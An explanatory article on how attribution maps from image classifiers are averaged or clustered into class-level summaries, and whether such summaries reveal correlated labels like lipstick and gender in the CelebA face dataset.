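# Class-level explanations of image classifiers built from local evidence, and whether they expose correlated labels in face datasets

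## What is a class-level explanation, and what would it mean for it to expose a bias?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a score for each label it has learned. Most are neural networks with millions of internal numbers. Training on labelled examples adjusts these numbers, but nobody can tell from them why one picture scored high and another low. Explanation methods are meant to show why. Some mark the parts of a single picture that contributed to its score. Others combine many such results into one description of what the model uses as evidence for a label in general, and researchers have used these descriptions to look for models that learned the wrong thing from their data.

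*FaceX* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that shows why local evidence needs to be pooled. A gender classifier trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, used lipstick as a shortcut. Heatmaps were computed for six random pictures, with warm colours on the regions that mattered most. They marked the mouth inconsistently, so a viewer could not pin down where the shortcut lay. Even when the mouth was marked, it was hard to tell that lipstick was the reason, since a smile or the shape of the lips would appear in the same place. More heatmaps would help only to a limited extent, because someone would have to look through a great many and form a general impression, a process that Sarridis and colleagues criticise as neither objective nor repeatable.

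CelebA classifiers usually perform multi-label classification, which means they assign many yes/no labels to the same image, and any number of them can be yes. A face can be Smiling, Young and Wearing_Hat at once, whereas a model that sorts pets into cats and dogs gives each image only one label. Each yes/no label is called an attribute and counts as its own class. A local explanation describes what influenced the model's decision on one image. An attribution map is a local explanation that scores every pixel or region by its influence on the output. It is also called a saliency map, attention map or heatmap.

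A class-level summary is one picture, table or set of rules that describes what a model uses as evidence for a class over many images. Many researchers call this a "global explanation". Sarridis and colleagues avoid the word "global" because the distinction between global and local is less clear when the global explanation consists of many local ones.

Such a summary can also be a list of numbers. In *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to pick out smiling women in CelebA and explained 30 of its decisions. Each explanation listed nine attributes, with a number for how strongly each would push the picture across the model's decision boundary. The average of the 30 lists showed that the model responded to open mouths and blur, neither of which should have counted. They point out that an attribution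 map could not have shown the effect of blur, because it only highlights the most important pixels.

### How an attribution map comes about

The most popular source of attribution maps in this field is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It applies to convolutional networks, which run small pattern detectors, or channels, across the picture in layer after layer. In the last of these layers each channel $k$ produces a coarse grid of numbers, its feature map $A^k$, with high values where the channel found its pattern. Let $y^c$ be the network's raw score for class $c$. Grad-CAM first works out how much each channel matters to that score:

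$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The derivative is the rate at which the class score would rise if the value in one cell of the grid rose slightly. Averaging it over all $Z$ cells gives the channel a single weight. The map is then the weighted sum of the feature maps, with every negative value set to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

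If two channels have weights 0.5 and −0.2, and their values in a cell over the mouth are 4 and 1, the cell gets 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8. If their values in a cell over the cheek are 0 and 3, the sum is −0.6 and that cell shows nothing.

The resulting map is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 by 14 cells, so on a picture 224 pixels wide each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, which can easily hold both lips and some chin. Enlarging the map to the size of the photograph adds no detail.

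Grad-CAM drops the negative values because they probably belong to other classes in the picture, and because maps that kept them sometimes highlighted more than the class in question. That reasoning suits a photograph of a cat and a dog, but in a yes/no face classifier the negative values are the evidence for the answer "not Male". *Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which compares attribution maps with one another, therefore takes the gradient of the absolute value $|y^c|$, so that a map shows the support for whichever answer the model gave. So two studies that both report "Grad-CAM for Male" may have mapped different evidence on women's faces.

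Selvaraju and colleagues wanted maps that differ between classes, because older methods based on pixel gradients gave almost the same picture for "cat" as for "dog". They also listed discovering dataset bias among the uses of their method.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a class score back through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share of it. According to *What is relevant in a text document?*, the shares in each layer add up to the original score. A share can count for or against the class, so LRP keeps the contrary evidence that Grad-CAM discards.

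### CelebA and its labels

Liu, Luo and colleagues presented CelebA in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014). It contains 202,599 photographs of about ten thousand celebrities. Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky's *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020) and Serianni and colleagues give the number as 2,022,599, which has one digit too many. In the commonly used version, the faces are cropped and aligned so that eyes and mouths are in roughly the same place in every photograph. Each photograph has 40 yes/no attributes. Some, like Bags_Under_Eyes, describe one part of the face, while others, like Young, Male and Attractive, depend on the whole face.

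A subset, CelebAMask-HQ, provides 30,000 of the pictures at higher resolution, with masks that outline 19 regions, including the upper lip, left eyebrow, hair, earrings and background. With these masks, a researcher can compute how much of an attribution map falls on the lips instead of judging it by eye.

Several CelebA attributes are correlated. Liu and colleagues noticed that Attractive and Heavy_Makeup tend to occur together. In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, Park and He (2026) computed the correlations among the 39 attributes other than Attractive over all the images, on a scale from −1 to 1. The strongest positive correlation is 0.802, between Wearing_Lipstick and Heavy_Makeup. Male has a correlation of −0.789 with Wearing_Lipstick and −0.667 with Heavy_Makeup. The correlation between Smiling and High_Cheekbones is 0.683.

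Liu and colleagues say only that "a professional labeling company" supplied CelebA's labels. The main check of their quality is *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022), in which two people independently labelled the same 1,000 pictures. They agreed at least 95 percent of the time on only 12 of the 40 attributes. They disagreed on eyeglasses in 3 pictures, on Male in 23, on lipstick in 133 and on high cheekbones in 512, where their agreement was no better than tossing a coin.

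The team then searched CelebA for duplicates of the same face and found 5,068 pairs, whose labels should match. The labels for Pointy_Nose differed in 860 pairs, those for Wearing_Lipstick in 159 and those for Male in 12. High_Cheekbones differed in only 343, so the original labellers were following some rule that the two new ones did not share. High_Cheekbones has a correlation of 0.683 with Smiling, so the rule may have been close to "the cheeks are raised, as in a smile". If this guess is right, a High_Cheekbones map centred on a smiling mouth shows that the model has learned its labels correctly.

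For the 12 most consistent attributes, Wu and colleagues also settled on correct values and counted the errors in CelebA's labels. The error rates differed greatly between "yes" and "no" labels. Of the faces labeled Bald, 43 percent were not bald, while 0.4 percent of those labeled not Bald were wrong. For Mouth_Slightly_Open, about 21 percent of the "no" labels were wrong, compared with 1.6 percent of the "yes" labels.

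Estimates of the dataset's overall error rate differ more than they seem to. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) reports a careful review of 100 random pictures, 15 of which had a labelling error, and projects about 30,000 faulty pictures in all. *MAAD-Face* (2020) estimates that 85 percent of labels are correct. That also leaves 15 percent wrong, but of labels rather than pictures, and with 40 labels per picture it means an average of six mistakes per picture. The reviewers must have differed a good deal in strictness, or in which labels they checked.

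Other faults involve gender. Ramaswamy and colleagues wanted to study classifiers across the Male label but could use only 26 of the other 39 attributes. They required that between 1 and 99 percent of the faces on each side of the Male label have the attribute, which ruled out most of the rest. Wearing_Lipstick is missing from their list, presumably because hardly any men in CelebA wear it. They also left out Blurry, because it had few positive examples, and Wearing_Necklace, because their cropped pictures did not show the neck. Even some of the remaining attributes seemed to change meaning with gender. For example, men labelled Young looked older to them than women labelled Young. In such a case the meaning of the label itself depends on gender, so resampling the pictures would not remove the correlation.

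*Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) describes CelebA's gender and age labels as often wrong. For the gender label, Male, this fits badly with the counts of Wu and colleagues, who found errors in 4.2 percent of the "yes" labels and 0.2 percent of the "no" labels. The label is consistent, but it is less clear what it records. Ramaswamy and colleagues could not tell whether it stands for sex assigned at birth, gender identity or outward presentation, and they assumed presentation because strangers had judged it from photographs. Vlassopoulos and colleagues also warn about labels of this kind, because if every man in a collection had short hair and every woman long hair, a Male attribute learned from it would stand for hair length as well as gender.

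### Measuring how far two labels go together

The usual measure for two yes/no variables is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Suppose a collection of 1,000 faces divides as follows.

| | Male | Not Male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 20 | 400 | 420 |
| No lipstick | 500 | 80 | 580 |
| Total | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |

Write $n_{11}$ for the faces with both labels, $n_{10}$ for lipstick without Male, $n_{01}$ for Male without lipstick, and $n_{00}$ for neither. Then

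$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}$$

The numerator is 20 × 80 − 400 × 500 = −198,400. The denominator is the square root of 420 × 580 × 520 × 480, about 246,600. The MCC of lipstick and Male is therefore about −0.80, and that of lipstick and not Male is about 0.80. MCC equals the Pearson correlation for yes/no variables, so the invented table's −0.80 is close to the −0.789 that Park and He found in the real labels.

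MCC measures the link between two attributes better than the plain rate of agreement, because two rare attributes "agree" on most pictures where both are absent. But it understates the link when one attribute nearly always implies the other and the reverse isn't true. For example, nearly every face with a moustache is labelled Male, but most men have no moustache, so the coefficient for that pair is only moderate.

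The result also depends on which variables go into the formula. Serianni and colleagues report an absolute MCC of 0.88 for Wearing_Lipstick and Male, but they computed it from their models' predictions and on the smaller CelebAMask-HQ dataset. The gap between 0.88 and 0.789 might mean that the models exaggerate the correlation, or only that the images differ.

### Three claims in one phrase

Suppose someone publishes an average heatmap for the label Male, with a bright patch on the lips, and writes that it exposes a bias. They could mean any of three things.

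The claim that an explanation exposes a bias could be about the data, meaning that the labels Male and Wearing_Lipstick are correlated. Counting the labels is enough to show this, without a model or a heatmap. It does not show where the correlation comes from, and Park and He say that their analysis cannot separate the effect of the choice of photographs from that of the labellers' habits.

It could be a claim about the model, that the classifier relies on lipstick to predict Male. A model relies on a feature if changing only that feature changes its output. The correlation in the data makes this reliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. On the 1,000 faces above, a model that used only lipstick would get Male right 900 times, but another model trained on the same pictures might use other features and ignore lipstick.

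Testing whether a classifier relies on a correlated attribute requires an intervention, and it is hard to change only that attribute. Ramaswamy and colleagues generated pairs of artificial faces meant to differ in apparent gender but share the attribute under study. An ordinary classifier's score for arched eyebrows moved by 0.41 when the change produced a masculine face with arched eyebrows, a rare combination in the training data, and by 0.094 when it produced a feminine face without them. This suggests that the classifier relies on gender, but Ramaswamy and colleagues concede that the edit may instead have failed to preserve the eyebrows.

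Reliance on lipstick is a bias only if lipstick is a spurious cue, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. CelebA's documentation does not settle what the Male label is supposed to record. Lipstick is a spurious cue unless the label records how a person presents, in which case makeup is arguably part of what the labellers were judging.

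The claim could also be that this reliance causes harm because the model makes more mistakes on some group. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of labels where the model does worst. The model that relies only on lipstick is right on 90 percent of the faces in the table but wrong on all 80 women without lipstick and all 20 men with it, so its worst-group accuracy is zero.

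A classifier's errors on a group also don't always show whether it relies on a correlated feature. Serianni and colleagues imagine a bird classifier that uses the bird, as it should, but does worse on land birds photographed over water, only because those birds are in flight and look smaller. By contrast, they found that the maps for Wearing_Lipstick spread well beyond the mouth, even though worst-group accuracy was moderately high. However, their accuracy calculation left out any group with less than 1 percent of the test pictures, which almost certainly removed men wearing lipstick, the group on which such a model would be expected to fail.

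Park and He, who averaged Grad-CAM maps for the Attractive label, warn that location alone does not establish which trait a model uses or whether a difference does harm. The next sections cover how the averaging works and then which of the three claims a class-level summary can support.

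## How are many attribution maps averaged into one summary?

Two researchers who average attribution maps from the same classifier can get different class-level summaries, because each has to choose which images to include, which output to explain, how to bring the maps to a common scale, whether to average over pixels or named parts of the image, and how to handle negative values.

### Which images, and which output

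A summary for Male could use the faces with that label, the faces that the model classifies as Male, or every face in the dataset. Researchers often filter the images further. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, took 100 pictures per class and dropped any with a wrong label or an ambiguous subject. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, offers a setting that includes only the images the model classified correctly. This setting keeps early training errors out of the average, but it is poorly suited to finding bias because it removes images that could reveal it, such as a picture of a man with lipstick that the model classified as a woman.

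In *Canonical Saliency Maps*, John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2021) averaged maps for a face recognition model over sets of 100 to 10,000 photographs. The main pattern was visible with 100 photographs, and the map hardly changed after 1,000.

An average over every image in a dataset can still miss a feature that the model uses. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) proved this for SHAP in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. SHAP scores a feature by how much the output changes when the feature's value becomes known, averaged over all the sets of other features that could already be known. The usual version fills in unknown features with values from other examples, which produces combinations that never occur in the data. They constructed a function that varied with both of its two features, with all the data points on a ring. By choosing the function's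 values off the ring, they made the SHAP score of one feature zero at every point on the ring.

They showed that a score of zero is safe evidence if the average runs over all combinations of values that occur separately. In a table of data, shuffling each column independently produces these combinations. Men wearing lipstick are one example, since both traits are common in CelebA but almost never occur together. Shuffling the pixels of photographs, however, produces noise rather than men with lipstick, so the fix does not carry over directly to images.

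The meaning of the average depends on which model output is explained. John and colleagues covered small patches of a face and recorded how far the model's confidence in that face's own class fell. For a gender classifier, the average therefore mixes evidence for "male" from men's faces with evidence for "female" from women's faces. In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) instead explain the logit, the raw score before it is converted into a probability. Suppose that covering the mouth lowers the logit by 2 on each of two faces. If it falls from 6 to 4, the probability goes from 0.998 to 0.982, a change of less than 0.02. If it falls from 1 to −1, the probability goes from 0.73 to 0.27. An average of probability changes therefore mostly reflects the faces on which the model was unsure, while an average of logit changes weights the two faces equally.

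### Bringing the maps to one scale

Attribution methods are designed to compare pixels within one image. *Global Saliency* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2019) points out that a score of 3 on one image may not mean the same as a score of 3 on another. Without rescaling, the maps with the largest values dominate the average. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2022) shows this problem in maps that different methods produced for the same image. Without normalisation, PolyCAM's high values outweighed SmoothGrad's low ones.

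A common remedy is to stretch each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1. Then a face on which the mouth scored 8 and a face on which nothing scored above 0.1 both get a spot at full brightness. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), whose maps show where a named concept appears, tests this with artificial tags added to photographs. Stretching each map separately could look competitive with the alternatives on images with the tag, but it substantially raised the scores on images without it. Using the same limits for all images, estimated from examples with and without the concept, avoided most of this increase.

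Prabhakaran and colleagues divide each score by the sum of the absolute scores in its image. Scores of 3 and −1 become 0.75 and −0.25, but so do scores of 0.3 and −0.1. Every image therefore gets the same weight in the average, even if no part of it made much difference.

With some attribution methods, including LRP, the pixel scores add up to the model's output, a property called completeness. Pfau and colleagues argue that such maps can be averaged without normalisation because their scale is meaningful. However, two of their models had clearly different distributions of attribution scores, even though a statistical test could not distinguish the models' confidence levels, so they normalised each model's scores separately. Ranking the parts of each image by score avoids this problem, because the highest-scoring part has rank 1 whatever the units, but it discards how much higher that part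 scored than the others.

### Averaging pixel by pixel

Adding up the scores at one pixel position makes sense only if that position shows the same thing in every picture. This is nearly true of face photographs, and they can be aligned more closely. John and colleagues fitted a three-dimensional face model to each photograph to find where every point of the face would lie on one standard frontal face, then averaged the scores on that standard face. On a separate collection of face photographs, they compared this method with averaging at the raw pixel positions and with a cruder alignment based on a few landmarks, such as the eyes. To judge each average map, they darkened the areas it marked and measured how much the model's performance dropped. The full mapping did best on every measure. The usual version of CelebA is only roughly aligned, so a pixel average over it is meaningful but somewhat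 blurred.

For a gender classifier trained on CelebA, the average map was brightest at the corners of the eyes. John and colleagues had expected the mouth, jaw and cheeks, where beards and bone structure show, and they suspected that the model was using eye make-up. They tried it on a few pictures from the internet. Its confidence in "male" fell for every man who wore eye make-up, sometimes enough to reverse the prediction, and its confidence in "female" fell somewhat for women without it. A few pictures are not enough to confirm that the model relies on make-up, but the average map gave them a specific hypothesis to test. The individual maps varied too much to suggest one.

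Another pixel average comes from the theory of how networks learn. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, studied the average gradient outer product. The gradient lists how fast the output $f$ changes with each input value. Multiplying this list by itself gives a matrix with an entry for every pair of inputs, and averaging the matrices over $n$ images gives $M$. To draw a map, one needs only its diagonal, which has one entry for each input $j$:

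$$M_{jj}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial f(x^{(s)})}{\partial x_j}\right)^2$$

An input gets a high value in the matrix if small changes to it change the output a lot on many images. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that training shapes a network's weights in proportion to this matrix. In fully connected networks trained on four CelebA attributes, the correlation between the matrix and the corresponding product of the first layer's weights was at least 0.97. The average therefore describes the network's learned weights as well as its behaviour on the sampled images.

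The map for Wearing_Lipstick highlighted the eyes. The classifier was right on 90.79 percent of the test faces. Replacing the lips in every test picture with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.66 points. Doing the same with the area around the eyes that the map had marked lowered it by 27.22 points, to not far above chance. This is much better evidence than the map alone that the classifier relied on that area, but it doesn't show which features there it used. Make-up is the obvious candidate, since Wearing_Lipstick and Heavy_Makeup are strongly correlated.

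Katakam turned the same quantity into a ready-made map for a whole dataset and tested when it works. Each test image was 8 by 8 pixels and contained a four-pixel shape that determined the class. The score was the number of pixels in both the shape and the area marked by the map, divided by the number in either, so a perfect map scores 1 and a random one about 0.06. In one task, where the shape stayed in place and changed the brightness of a noisy background, the dataset map scored 0.337. When the shape appeared at random positions and angles, it scored 0.080, barely above chance. Integrated Gradients, which makes a separate map for each image, scored 0.540 on these moving shapes, so the individual maps contained evidence that was lost when averaged by position.

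Katakam also reports success on more realistic scenes of geometric objects, but the evidence is weak. The dataset map scored 0.149, compared with 0.109 for Integrated Gradients and 0.130 for a random map, and the dataset map's brightest pixel never fell on an object.

### Averaging over named parts

When objects appear in different positions across images, averaging requires units that mean the same thing in every image. Pixels don't meet this requirement, nor do superpixels, the patches of similar colour that many methods use. Prabhakaran and colleagues use shapes. They label each shape with one of six geometric names and one of eight sizes, then add up the scores for each label, such as "small circle" or "large elongated structure", over all images of a class. In their results, a galaxy classifier recognised spirals by rectangular cores and complex arms. These labels would be too coarse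 for faces, because an eye and an earring could both count as small circles.

Part names are more useful, but someone has to supply them. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, labelled parts by hand in 15 percent of the images in each class of two datasets, then transferred the names to similar images by matching features inside the network. On a third dataset that already had part labels, the transferred names were right for 84 percent of segments on average. Their summary is a list of rules. To build it, they searched each image for the smallest sets of segments that kept at least 90 percent of the class score when everything else was blurred, then picked the combinations of parts, such as head, wing and beak, that covered the most images. They left the background out of their rules about the relative positions of parts because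 they considered it uninformative. A search for bias would need to include it, since the background can be the spurious cue.

Averaging inside a named segment goes back to Pfau and colleagues. They had 12,563 photographs of skin lesions in seven diagnostic classes, many with ink marks that show where to take a biopsy. A classifier might treat the ink as a sign of disease. They trained a second network to find the inked pixels and took the mean attribution over these pixels in each image. They then averaged these means over the validation images and called the result global saliency.

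They first tested the score by checking whether it follows the bias in the training data. In the original training set, the share of pictures with ink ranged from 48 percent for moles to 76 percent for actinic keratoses, a precancerous condition. They also made a balanced set with ink on 66 percent of the pictures in every class, and a set with ink on every picture. If the score works, it should vary more between classes for the model trained on the original data. It did, except for the class "Other", but the fall in variance from 0.007 to 0.003 after balancing was not statistically significant (P = 0.33).

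They also checked whether high attribution on ink predicts mistakes. They computed accuracy on the images with the least attribution on ink, then recomputed it as they added images with more. Accuracy rose for melanoma and seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth (rank correlation 0.81), and fell for the other classes (−0.89). This is consistent with the model using ink as evidence for those two diagnoses. Over all classes together, the results were preliminary and mixed. Two of the four combinations of attribution method and averaging rule failed to predict errors.

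Label correlation does not explain why the model favoured melanoma and seborrheic keratosis. Only 58 percent of the pictures of each in the original training set had ink, a smaller share than in four of the other five classes. Pfau and colleagues suspect the reason is that ink looks like dark pigment. Their best evidence that the model relied on ink comes from painting over everything except the ink with a single colour. The model trained on the original data kept its diagnosis for 52 percent of the pictures. The model trained on balanced data switched to "Other", its closest option to giving no diagnosis, for 79 percent.

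Hinns and Martens object that a lone score means nothing. If ink scores 15, a reader cannot tell whether that is a lot, because the score depends on the attribution method, the dataset and the model. It has to be compared with another score, such as that of the lesion, or of the ink in another model. Pfau and colleagues did compare classes and models, so the objection applies more to a lone score than to their study. But they scored only the ink segment, and they had to suspect the ink before they could measure it.

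### Segment Attribution Tables

Hinns and Martens answer their own objection by scoring many segments at once. A Segment Attribution Table has a row for every named segment in an image. If $A_p$ is the attribution map's score at pixel $p$, and segment $i$ is a set $S_i$ of $N_i$ pixels, the segment's mean attribution is

$$\bar a_i=\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{p\in S_i}A_p$$

A segment's average score is the total of the scores inside it divided by its number of pixels. A pair of eyes with 200 pixels and a total score of 0.8 gets 0.004. A mane with 4,000 pixels and a total of 8 gets only 0.002, although it contributed ten times as much. Small parts with concentrated evidence therefore score higher, which helps with watermarks but can understate the contribution of hair. The table also records each segment's size and total so that readers can check for this effect.

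Hinns and Martens then take the absolute value of the mean, $|\bar a_i|$. If half the pixels on the lips score 0.02 and the other half −0.02, their mean is 0 and the lips rank last. If they had taken absolute values before averaging, the lips would have scored 0.02. They chose to let opposite signs cancel so that parts whose scores mostly have the same sign rank higher.

Values from different images don't cancel in this way, because they have already lost their signs. Suppose lipstick counts against Male on women's faces and bare lips count for Male on men's faces. Both effects raise the score of the lips, so the table shows that lips matter but not in which direction. Maps of squared gradients have the same limitation. Prabhakaran and colleagues avoid it by totaling supporting and opposing evidence separately.

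Finally, Hinns and Martens rank the segments within each image and combine the tables. Since a segment may be missing from many images, they offer two ways of averaging. Relative aggregation averages over only the images that contain the segment. Absolute aggregation averages over all images and counts a missing segment as zero, or, for ranks, as one place below the last segment found. The choice can reverse a result, as in this invented class of 100 images:

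| Segment | Images containing it | Mean score where present | Relative aggregate | Absolute aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 20 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Eyes | 100 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Relative aggregation ranks the watermark first because it matters more in the images where it occurs, while absolute aggregation ranks the eyes first because they matter more over the class as a whole. Both rankings are correct, but someone looking for a spurious cue would want the relative figure, together with the number of images it is based on.

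For a standard classifier of everyday objects, Hinns and Martens asked ChatGPT for twelve distinctive parts of each class, edited the lists and used a segmentation model to find the parts. For Chihuahuas, the eyes ranked first, followed by other parts of the face. Six attribution methods ranked the parts in largely the same order, but Hinns and Martens warn that some of this similarity comes from the segmentation. Their main ranking used absolute aggregation, so a part that the segmentation model often failed to find ranked near the bottom whichever attribution method they used.

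They then looked for shortcuts in photographs of six actions, in which the training pictures tie each action to a setting, with climbers on rock walls and divers under water. They trained one network on these pictures and another on a mixture that included some test pictures with other settings. In the tables for climbing, diving and fishing, the person gained importance in the second network, while rock, water and sea generally lost it. But the person ranked first in only one of the six tables. The second network's training also included random cropping and flipping, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the more varied settings.

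Hinns and Martens got firmer evidence from a correlation they planted themselves. They trained networks to tell horses from zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra pictures, and varied the share of zebras that had one. Position-based methods struggle with a mark that changes position, and Hinns and Martens expect that clustering the maps would split the watermark into a group for each corner. In their tables, the watermark stood out once about 15 percent of the zebra training pictures had it. The accuracy gap between test pictures with watermarks and the same pictures without them stayed small until the share passed 25 percent. It then grew from 3.6 to 50 points, while the watermark's average rank moved only from about 2.3 to 1.5. At 50 points, the network had learned nothing but the watermark and called every picture without one a horse.

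So the tables showed a shortcut that accuracy did not yet reveal, but the conditions were favourable. Hinns and Martens knew about the watermark and substituted it for the neck in their list of twelve segments. They also made the tables from a test set that they describe as fully watermarked. (The horses probably had no mark, since otherwise a network that looked only at watermarks could not have scored 100 percent on that set.) In a real collection the mark would be rarer. If it had rank 2.3 on a fifth of the pictures and were missing from the rest, absolute aggregation would give it an average rank of about 10 out of 12, assuming that the other eleven segments appeared in every picture. The experiment shows that the tables are sensitive to a cue somebody has already named, but it does not test whether they would reveal one that nobody suspected.

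### What people infer from an average

The only study here of how people read such averages used tabular data, not images. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten developers who used explanation tools. All ten relied on rankings of features by mean absolute attribution score, often to get a general idea of what a model had learned, and some knew that the mean could mislead.

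Okeson and colleagues compared this ranking with three others, based on the range between a feature's highest and lowest scores, that range without the top and bottom 5 percent, and how often the feature was among the top three for an individual case. In a model that used US census data to predict whether a person earned over $50,000 a year, capital loss ranked eighth by the mean but second by the range, because of a few extreme cases. Capital gain ranked third by the mean but was among the top three for only 20 percent of people. Weekly working hours had a much lower mean than capital gain (0.43 against 0.73) but were among the top three for 34 percent. A similar count for the invented watermark above would show that it mattered in at most 20 out of 100 images.

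Seven of the developers then explained a model twice, first with the usual ranking and then with all four. With the usual ranking, most described the model by its top three to five features. The other rankings made them less sure of those answers, and one no longer knew which plot to trust. They had been too confident at first, even though they already had plots of every feature's full distribution. Since everyone saw the usual ranking first, some of the new doubt may have come from being asked again.

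The disagreements between rankings were also useful. Five of the seven treated them as something to investigate, and one traced capital gain's high rank to outliers in the data. But several doubted they would have time to compare four rankings in their ordinary work.

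## What does an average hide, and can grouping the explanations recover it?

Suppose a classifier recognises 80 of 100 horse pictures by the animal's shape and the other 20 by a copyright tag in the corner. If each attribution map gives a total score of 1 to whichever cue decided the picture, the average map gives 0.8 to the horse and 0.2 to the tag, although the classifier never combined the two cues in a single picture. A classifier that relied 80 percent on shape and 20 percent on the tag in every picture would have the same average. Without the tags, the first classifier would lose all its evidence on 20 pictures, while the second would lose a fifth of its evidence on every picture and might still get them all right.

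In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe a network that recognised some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. The average of its maps highlighted only the centre of the picture, so they sort the maps into groups of similar ones and examine each group separately.

### Sorting the maps into clusters

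Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) starts by computing an LRP map for every picture of interest, usually all those of one class. It uses the maps instead of the pictures because the aim is to group the classifier's ways of deciding, and two pictures can look alike but get their scores for different reasons. SpRAy then shrinks all the maps to the same small size, which speeds up the later steps.

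The next step is a similarity graph, in which each map is a point with links to the maps most like it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give a common formula for the strength of a link between maps $h_i$ and $h_j$:

$$s_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The numerator is the squared difference between the two maps, summed over all pixels, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the similarity falls as the difference grows. The similarity is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for very different ones.

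To find groups in this graph, SpRAy puts the similarities into a matrix $S$ and each map's total similarity to the others into a diagonal matrix $D$. It then computes the eigenvalues of $L = I - D^{-1}S$. If the graph consists of several groups with no links between them, $L$ has one eigenvalue of zero for each group. Weak links between the groups raise all but one of these zeros slightly. For example, if four maps form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.01 between maps from different pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.04, 1.98 and 1.98. The large jump after the second eigenvalue, called an eigengap, suggests two clusters. The matching eigenvectors give each map a few coordinates, which an ordinary clustering algorithm uses to assign the maps to clusters. Somebody then has to look at pictures from each cluster and work out what they have in common.

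Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image model, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. Both did well on horses, but on some horse pictures the Fisher vector classifier's explanation maps centred on the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag, which nobody had previously noticed. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decisions but left the network's almost unchanged. When the researchers added a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from car to horse.

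SpRAy sorted the horse maps into four clusters, which centred on the horse and rider, hurdles and other riding scenery, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide pictures. So it can separate a strategy that a classifier uses on a minority of a class's images. However, Lapuschkin and colleagues had already seen the tag in individual maps, so SpRAy did not discover this strategy.

Their aeroplane example is better evidence that SpRAy can find something new. The neural network only accepted square pictures, so they had padded the borders, and on aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue. SpRAy found a cluster of maps centred on this padding, a pattern they had missed when they looked through the maps of all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

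### Scoring classes for suspicious clusters

Reading the eigenvalues class by class is practical for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, therefore extended SpRAy with a score that ranks the classes. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around it.) They cluster the maps of a class in several ways. For each clustering $C$, they compute a separability $R(C)$, which is high if the clusters are far apart compared with the spread inside them. The score of the class is the average over the set $\mathbb{K}$ of clusterings:

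$$\tau=\frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{C\in\mathbb{K}}R(C)$$

They first tested the score on handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, they trained a network on a set in which about 20 percent of the examples of that digit were coloured and all other examples were white. They then coloured every digit in the validation set. If a network had learned to use the colour, its accuracy would drop sharply from the usual 98 or 99 percent.

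The score was high for the digits 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9. For all of these except 1, accuracy on the coloured digits fell below 30 percent, so the score had identified networks that relied on colour. The network for 1 made comparatively few errors. The score missed the network for 8, which often misclassified coloured digits as 8 although its score was close to zero.

On ImageNet, Anders and colleagues checked by eye for suspicious features in the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, a higher score was a strong sign of a suspicious feature. In the other two groups, the ranking predicted suspicious features no better than chance, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes had them. A high score is therefore a reason to inspect a class, but suspicious features can't be ruled out just because the score is low.

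A high score can also come from something harmless. In the class "swimming trunks", the two clusters that contributed most to the score contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks. The third contained men's bare upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but are not part of the label's meaning. Without someone to judge the clusters, the method would have ranked the harmless ones first.

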